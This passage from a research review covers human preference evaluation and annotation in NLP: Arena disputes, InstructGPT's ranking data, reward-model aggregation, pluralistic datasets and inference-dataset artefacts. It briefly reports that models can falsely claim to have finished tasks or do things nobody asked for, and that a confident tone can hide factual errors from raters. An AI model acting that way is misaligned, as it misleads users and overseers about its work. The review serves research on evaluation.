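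The 17-point gap doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but a developer with many entries can exploit that kind of luck. Much larger gains would have to come from real differences between versions. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if "best" means most popular with Arena's voters, but a developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions may be picking the one with the longest and most cheerful answers.

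They also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues said that only a few favoured companies knew about it, while Arena said that it was open to everyone under a policy published in March 2024. Arena also rejected the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The dispute over this share is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those that publish only their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a total of 38.6%.

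Arena promised to show which models it had retired. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. It did not accept Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from a paid evaluation service by June 2026. Its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

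In October 2026, Arena added a ranking for alignment, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It covers whether models do things nobody asked for, credit statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. These questions are closer to fact than to taste, but users can easily miss a false claim of completion if they don't check the work.

### Repeating an evaluation

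Repeating a sound evaluation with similar judges should give a similar result, but often nobody can repeat it. In 2023, Anya Belz and colleagues concluded that missing information, unresponsive authors and flawed experiments made it impossible to assess whether earlier human evaluations in NLP were reproducible. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites this work, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) still treats poor reporting as an obstacle, despite newer checklists and standard forms for describing an evaluation. The problem now also affects automated evaluation, because researchers use human scores to check language models that act as judges.

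Papers often leave out details about their judges that can change the results. Of the 45 papers Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 14 did not give the number of judges and 32 did not give the workers' qualifications. When the researchers repeated their own rating task with workers from countries where English is not the main language, the average coherence score for human-written stories fell from about 4 to 3.45. Yet only 11 of the 45 papers mentioned limiting the task to English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English.

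Better reporting would make it possible to repeat an evaluation, but would not guarantee the same result. The three days of story ratings used the same instructions, stories and entry requirements, but still led to different conclusions about GPT-2. In a small test of repeatability on Arena in 2025, the scores of two identical models differed by no more than the margins of error. Those margins account only for random variation in which votes came in. If the site starts to attract people with different tastes, the scores could change by more.

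## Preference comparisons that train chat models

Developers also use preference comparisons to train chat models. A misjudged comparison matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because it can affect the answers every user gets instead of only distorting a ranking.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of its later chat models. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next piece of a text. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. The researchers changed this behaviour in three steps:

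1. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 training examples.
2. Models produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Contractors ranked the answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The chat model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the chat model to raise its scores.

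Writing the answers was a production task. Ranking them produced training labels, though the work resembled evaluation. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings held between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped any ties.

After training, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A separate group who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the particular tastes of the people who trained it. Both groups, however, came from the same two suppliers.

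### The people who ranked the answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were closer to temporary staff than to typical crowdworkers, since they received training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that covered four things:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, such as toxic, sexual or political ones
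- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers
- how well they answered sensitive requests themselves, in the researchers' opinion
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

OpenAI could not legally recruit by background, so it used the last item instead. The first two items would remove careless applicants, but also careful ones who disagreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

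Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and a third as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user made a dangerous request, a contractor could therefore correctly choose a useful answer over a polite refusal in training, and the refusal in the evaluation. In this respect the task was prescriptive, because contractors applied OpenAI's priorities. For borderline cases, however, the evaluation instructions asked "which output would you rather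 receive from a customer assistant", which invites a personal opinion.

InstructGPT answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin by saying that nobody could accurately predict what would happen. The researchers suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts.

Contractors who supplied training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so screening did not produce an unusually like-minded team. An agreement rate of 72.6% could mean that every comparison divides people about 84 to 16, or that everyone agrees on 45% of comparisons and opinion splits evenly on the rest. The training data can't show which is closer, because most comparisons went to only one contractor each, to save money.

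### What a score can't record

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses to rank chatbots. It gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible.

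If 60% of people always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B, the best fit is a probability of 0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same if everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60% of the time.

| | 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | Everyone chooses A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted gap in scores | 0.41 | 0.41 |
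| Two people make the same choice | 52% | 52% |
| One person makes the same choice twice | 100% | 52% |

Neither the reward model nor inter-annotator agreement can show whether people hold different preferences or are unsure of their own. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people again, or look for people who choose consistently across similar questions.

The difference matters when the chat model learns from the scores. Always giving answer A does little harm if people are nearly indifferent, but if they are divided, 40% of them get the answer they like less every time. Training pushes the chat model towards A in both cases. OpenAI restrained this push with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained in the first step. But at the strength OpenAI used (0.02), and ignoring a term that preserved general language skills, the ideal solution would multiply the odds of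 A over B by e^(0.41/0.02), or several hundred million. Real training need not get that far, but it can clearly turn a small gap in scores into a strong tendency to give A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. The paper proves that, when every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

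This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people think A is best. Without C in the data, A would have won. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer never decided to favour compromises. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because if A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

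A comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on university applications and learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

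### Why people choose different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref, in which four annotators had compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five had rated each pair. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

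They then read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several. The eight most common were:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, the model describes itself as one or acts like one | 20% | 22% |
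| Errors | One answer contains a false statement | 14% | 24% |
| Artistic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |

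The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than error. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. When Jiang and colleagues asked people to explain their inference labels, the explanations matched linguists' earlier guesses poorly.

Reward models' scores barely reflected these disagreements between annotators. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers.

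Preferences also vary with where people live and what they want to talk about. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, through the platform Prolific. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to discuss their values in some conversations and controversial subjects in others. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

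PRISM is a descriptive dataset, and its participants were given no guidelines on what makes a reply good. In a survey beforehand, they largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied much more.

Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. People with different backgrounds also asked the same things. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when people asked nearly identical questions, their preferences differed.

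The models' rankings changed with the topic and the participants. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. Some of these changes may be noise, because random samples of 100 participants also changed the order of the top ten.

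In the American sample, no model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model is unlikely to satisfy everyone. But 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance, and someone who slightly preferred another reply may have been happy with this one too. When the researchers let 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone, non-white participants tended to get one they rated lower than the model a representative group chose. The whole sample was mostly white, Western and educated.

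### Confident wording and factual errors

Errors were involved in up to a quarter of the divided pairs, and people can miss them for reasons unrelated to their values. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes false statements harder to notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers from Prolific, who could not see these instructions, marked factual errors and had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a smaller set of answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

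| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

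Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Confidence may make an answer seem better, or good answers may sound more confident. If a reward model learns that people prefer confident answers, it can reward a confident tone whether or not the facts are right. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

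When a comparison has a checkable answer, such as a sum or the date of a battle, using a reference answer or a trained fact-checker works better than counting preferences. A program can often check code or arithmetic. For tone, length or values, there may be no correct answer, and the result depends on whom the developer asks.

Many comparisons mix objective and subjective judgements. One answer may be friendly but contain a false date, while the other is accurate but curt. If the annotator picks the friendly answer, the choice doesn't show whether they missed the error or decided that it mattered less than the tone. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that comparisons also don't separate what annotators personally like from what they think is good for the public. Asking separate questions about accuracy, style and acceptability would help, though each label would cost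 more.

### Written principles

Developers can reduce their dependence on annotators' opinions by writing principles for how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model applies such principles to supply some of the preferences. This gives the training of chat models the consistency of prescriptive annotation.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses people's disagreements and may impose a narrow set of values. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues instead that developers should start from a non-negotiable minimum, even though this excludes many preferences people have.

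These positions conflict less if the fixed principles cover serious harm and users decide matters such as tone and length. Disputes are harder to resolve on questions such as abortion, where people also disagree about what counts as harm, and someone still has to decide which questions the principles should settle.

### Separate reward models

Another remedy is to train a reward model, or a whole chat model, for each group or person. To test how much the choice of group matters, Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, then trained versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

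The members of each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group, so a model trained for women or for conservatives would still misrepresent many of them. A separate model for each person would avoid this, but it would need many choices from every user. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that many such methods also need a record of which annotator made each choice, which pooled data often lacks. Keeping that record brings back the privacy risks of modelling individual annotators.

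In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that groups might use separate models trained on their own values, but noted that these models may also affect people outside the groups. For example, users may like a model that writes insults about a minority, even though the people it insults have no say in its training.

### Scores with a spread

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer, much as a classifier can learn a label distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one that gives each answer an average score and a variance. They treated a score difference under 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.

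This method can separate the two populations that look the same under Bradley–Terry. Suppose the difference between A's and B's scores follows a bell curve, with 60% of the curve favouring A. If the standard deviation is 3, about 63% of people strongly prefer one answer or the other. If the standard deviation is 0.5, fewer than 1% do, and two-thirds call it a tie. The method works only if annotators can report ties and strong preferences, because both curves would produce the same data if annotators could only choose A or B.

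The researchers tested whether the predicted spread identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. It did so only weakly, with a ROC AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, but Bradley–Terry models scored slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The new model and the Bradley–Terry models predicted individual preferences with almost the same accuracy.

Keeping raters' disagreements in the training data may also help. Ali and colleagues report that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. However, each answer had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave the models about three times as many examples. A fair test would give both methods the same number of examples.

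Knowing the spread still leaves several problems:

- A spread for each answer doesn't show that the same people keep wanting the same thing. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes this objection. Two answers may each divide people evenly, but the model can't tell whether the same half likes both.
- The chat model may still learn to give one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.
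- Some of the spread may not reflect preferences at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often choose an answer without having any real preference. Treating such choices as diverse values would preserve noise.

A model could instead vary its answers to match how common each view is among people, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few researchers have tried to train a model this way. Such variation is more suitable when a user asks for a poem than when they ask about a medicine.

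### Recruiting more widely

Larger and more varied groups of annotators are an obvious improvement on 40 contractors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, an earlier Anthropic dataset.

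| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Meta hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. PRISM's participants had received £9 an hour. The prompts with ten or more annotators are especially useful because they show how people disagree about the same answers.

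Recruiting a wider range of annotators achieves little if they have to choose between near-identical answers. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort that draws on their faith, but that preference can't appear in the data if all the candidate answers are secular.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that this happens often. They asked 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a position that matched only 41% of the people surveyed. That figure is rough, because each person's position came from only a few choices and even random choices would have spread people out, but random choices would not explain why the models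 all leaned the same way.

To solve this, the researchers asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In a separate test, they tried to train models to favour particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers barely changed, but those trained on the more varied sets beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results, so the test shows that the varied answers made the values learnable, but it doesn't show that people preferred the resulting models.

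### What laboratories disclose

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, developers had not yet applied these pluralistic methods to widely available models. Laboratories still use people's preferences, however. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic describes the model and its testing. Anthropic says it works with "data work platforms" whose workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working conditions.

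Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of workers or their countries, pay or instructions. Ouyang and colleagues' account of InstructGPT gave all of these except pay, so readers could at least ask how the preferences of 40 contractors might have affected the model.

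## Sentences written by crowdworkers for inference datasets

OpenAI's contractors wrote answers for InstructGPT as well as ranking them. Researchers have studied the side effects of such writing most closely in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs of sentences. Earlier hand-labelled inference datasets were generally too small to train a neural network well. SICK, from 2014, had about 10,000 pairs.

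To get that many, the researchers had Mechanical Turk workers write half of each pair. A worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions. One had to be definitely true of the photo, one had to be possibly true, and one had to be definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

- Definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
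- Possibly true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The original caption became the premise, and the three new sentences became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction. The worker started from each label and wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas in a labelling task the worker chooses a label for an existing text.

Using photos also made it clearer whether two sentences were about the same thing, which was hard to tell for the pair about the Mughal Prime Minister. People who describe a single photo can usually assume that both sentences are about the same thing.

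About 2,500 workers took part, writing about 228 sentences each on average. A help page included an instruction not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, as a few workers had done.

Bowman and colleagues then had four other workers label each of about 57,000 pairs. They found random guessing in an early batch, deleted it and restricted the task to about 30 trusted workers. With the writer's own label as a fifth vote, at least three people agreed on 98% of the pairs and all five on 58%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall, and lowest for neutral pairs (0.60).

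The majority label matched the writer's for 91.2% of these pairs and differed for 6.8%. The other 2.0% had no majority label. The rest of the corpus has only the writer's label. If those pairs are similar, a majority vote would fail to confirm about 45,000 of their labels.

### Guessing the label from half of the pair

The workers who checked the labels judged each pair separately, so they were unlikely to notice patterns across thousands of pairs. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for such patterns in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true without knowing what the photo shows, so the classifier should have done little better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for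 the most common label. On MNLI, which was built the same way from more varied texts, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.4%.

A third of guesses about SNLI's labels would be right by chance, so 67% accuracy doesn't mean that two-thirds of the hypotheses reveal their labels. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives about half: (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.5.

The patterns it used are called annotation artefacts. They come from the way people were asked to write, and a model can use them as shortcuts. Three are visible in the sentences written for one caption, in which a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock talks to two men:

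- Entailment: the dock has "at least three people" on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- Contradiction: she is "not taking money" for the sticks.

For entailment, workers often dropped details, such as an exact number or a person's gender, or replaced "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added something the caption did not mention, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used words such as "no" and "nobody", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. Cats appear in many contradictions, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

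These habits also affected sentence length. Neutral hypotheses had a median of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Some of the habits may have come from the instructions. The example about the dogs removes the number, mentions "animals" and "outdoors", and adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers.

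Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly single words give away a label:

p(label | word) = number of hypotheses with the word and the label / number of hypotheses with the word

In their counts for SNLI, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, and 88% of those were contradictions. They also trained a classifier without premises on each of ten datasets, including these six:

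| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences, and people labelled them | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified captions, which people labelled | 42.4% | 42.4% |
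| SciTail | Science questions and answers, which people labelled | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |

The relative gains over the baseline were largest for the two datasets whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote. Accuracy was about double the baseline on SNLI, 57% above it on MNLI and 32% above it on SPR. A classifier can also score well without the premise by using general knowledge, which is enough to judge SPR hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". General knowledge can't explain the result for "sleeping", since it is plausible that a man is sleeping.

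Models that are given the premise can use the same shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier labelled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it mislabelled. The best of three models given the premise scored 86.5% on all of SNLI's test pairs, 93.4% on the easy ones and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard ones.

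The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. They are probably right, but results on the hard pairs underestimate it. Mislabelled pairs are likely to end up among the hard ones. The wording of hard pairs also tends to point to a wrong answer, which lowers the score of a model that relies on wording cues, even if that reliance would do no harm on neutrally worded pairs.

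### Stereotypes in the written sentences

SNLI's writers had to invent details that the captions left out. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, studied what they invented about different groups of people. For each word in a premise, they looked for words that were unusually common in the hypotheses written for it, using pointwise mutual information:

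PMI = log [P(both words) / (P(premise word) × P(hypothesis word))]

PMI is zero if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. When a caption mentioned women, the words with the highest PMI included "gossip", "husbands" and "actresses". For men they included "supervisors" and "contractors", and for girls "ballerinas".

Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in sentences written for the neutral label. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking for something that "might be" true encourages people to draw on stereotypes. For a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote "The Muslims are terrorists." The neutral label is correct under the rules of the task because the caption neither states this nor rules it out, so other workers could confirm the label without objecting to the sentence.

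PMI can be high for rare words, and the researchers included any pair of words that occurred together at least five times, so their lists show that some of the 570,000 sentences contain stereotypes, but not how many. Associations with race and nationality were less clear, partly because workers often wrote a contradiction by swapping one nationality for another.

There is also no direct evidence about which workers wrote the offensive sentences. Rudinger and colleagues mention personal experience, culture, politics, social class and anonymity as possible causes, but call these explanations speculative. One of their reviewers suggested that some workers may have tried to make their contradictions outrageous. To test the effect of workers' backgrounds, researchers would have to survey the writers, as Sap and colleagues did with people who rated toxic posts.

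### Models that recognise the writer

Individual writers also have their own habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, all of which record who wrote each example.

Giving BERT each writer's identifying number along with the text raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be due to chance. BERT could also often identify prolific writers from the text alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most prolific CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the five most prolific MNLI writers.

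Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work it had not seen in training. For five groups of less prolific OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. The smallest group had written only about 44 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but accuracy fell for all five groups. On MNLI, the results ranged from a drop of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

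A drop in accuracy might only mean that the new writers' examples were harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data. This should make little difference if the examples are simply hard, but should help if accuracy depends on learning the person's style. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both sets of questions and hardly changed on MNLI. MNLI has about 400,000 examples from 380 people, so accuracy depended less on any one person's style. They did not test SNLI.

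Some researchers recommend using different writers for the training and test data. Suppose one person writes a quarter of a set of multiple-choice questions and usually makes the correct answer the longest. If a random split puts that person's questions in both sets, a model can learn to pick the longest answer and score well. It will do worse on questions from its eventual users, who wrote none of the training data. Testing it on questions from new writers would reveal this before anyone relied on the score.

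Testing a model on sentences by new writers doesn't reveal habits that most people share. If the new writers also use "nobody" mainly in contradictions, the model can still use that word as a shortcut to predict the label.

### Changing the writing task

One possible remedy is to give writers better instructions or more material to work from. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tried this in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* with 19 professional annotators, who wrote 8,500 pairs under each of five versions of the task. Throughout the project, the researchers gave the annotators feedback and discouraged patterns such as making entailments shorter than contradictions.

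The researchers checked each set for artefacts with a classifier given only the hypotheses. To test how useful the pairs were as training data, they trained the language model RoBERTa on each set and then on eight other language tasks. RoBERTa averaged 67.3 on those tasks when it was not first trained on any inference pairs.

| What the writers had | Accuracy without the premise | Average score on other tasks |
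|---|---|---|
| One sentence and empty boxes, as for MNLI | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| A whole paragraph and empty boxes | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| Boxes already containing the premise, to edit | 40.4% | 69.6 |
| Boxes already containing a similar sentence, to edit | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| A second sentence that the new one had to contrast with | 56.9% (two labels) | 69.2 |

Editing the premise nearly removed the artefacts that this classifier could find. One writer turned a sentence about a view that promotes Deaf people's rights into a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote". Most of the words stay the same whatever the label, so a classifier can learn little about the label from them. The contrast task had no neutral label, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

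All four changes produced worse training data than the plain task. Bowman and colleagues suggest that an open request encourages creativity, and that in training data this benefit outweighs the harm from artefacts. They think the new methods may still be useful for test data, where artefacts inflate scores.

Feedback alone seems to have had little effect. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 57.9% on the plain version and 56.8% on an MNLI sample of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two datasets had different source texts and writers.

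### Pairing sentences automatically

If writing sentences causes artefacts, researchers could instead pair existing sentences and pay people only to label them. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) tested two ways of doing this. The first used a program to search news stories or Wikipedia for similar sentences. The second took matching sentences from Wikipedia in English and another language, and translated the foreign one into English. A label cost 15 to 17.5 cents and a written hypothesis 30 to 40 cents, so the same budget bought about twice as many automatic pairs as written ones.

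There were more automatic pairs than written ones, but this did not make up for their lower quality. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on written pairs and then on five other tasks, its average score rose by 0.3 points with news sentences and fell by 0.5 with Wikipedia sentences. With the three sets of automatic pairs, it fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points.

Vania and colleagues call their results clearly negative, but some comparisons were not. With BERT instead of RoBERTa, all five sets raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points. On tests of inference itself, written Wikipedia pairs and pairs of similar Wikipedia sentences did about equally well (53.6% and 53.8%). The results still don't favour automatic pairing overall, and the pairs made by translation did worst on the inference tests.

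The automatic pairs had their own artefact, which was word overlap. Among similar news sentences, entailed pairs shared 47% of their words on average and contradictory pairs 22%, compared with 24% and 18% for written news pairs. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share many words.

### Writing until a model fails

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) still used human writers but gave them a financial reason to avoid shortcuts. A Mechanical Turk worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis and immediately saw how a model labelled it. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked the sentences that fooled the model, and the writer earned a bonus for each one they confirmed. After each round, the researchers trained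 a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process.

In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The worker's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neutral. No single word in the hypothesis indicates the correct label.

Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses scored 71.4% on SNLI, but 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the test sets from the three rounds. Guessing would score 33%, so the shortcuts were weaker but still present. A version that also saw the passages scored only slightly higher on the last two rounds, at 48.9% and 44.4%. These test sets contain only sentences that had fooled a model, so the scores do not show how well RoBERTa handled ordinary sentences.

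Nie and colleagues followed the advice to separate writers by using some people's sentences only in the test data. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these people's sentences and 53.7% on the test data as a whole. The researchers call the difference negligible, but four points could matter when comparing two models. The gap could come from unfamiliar writing styles or from harder sentences.

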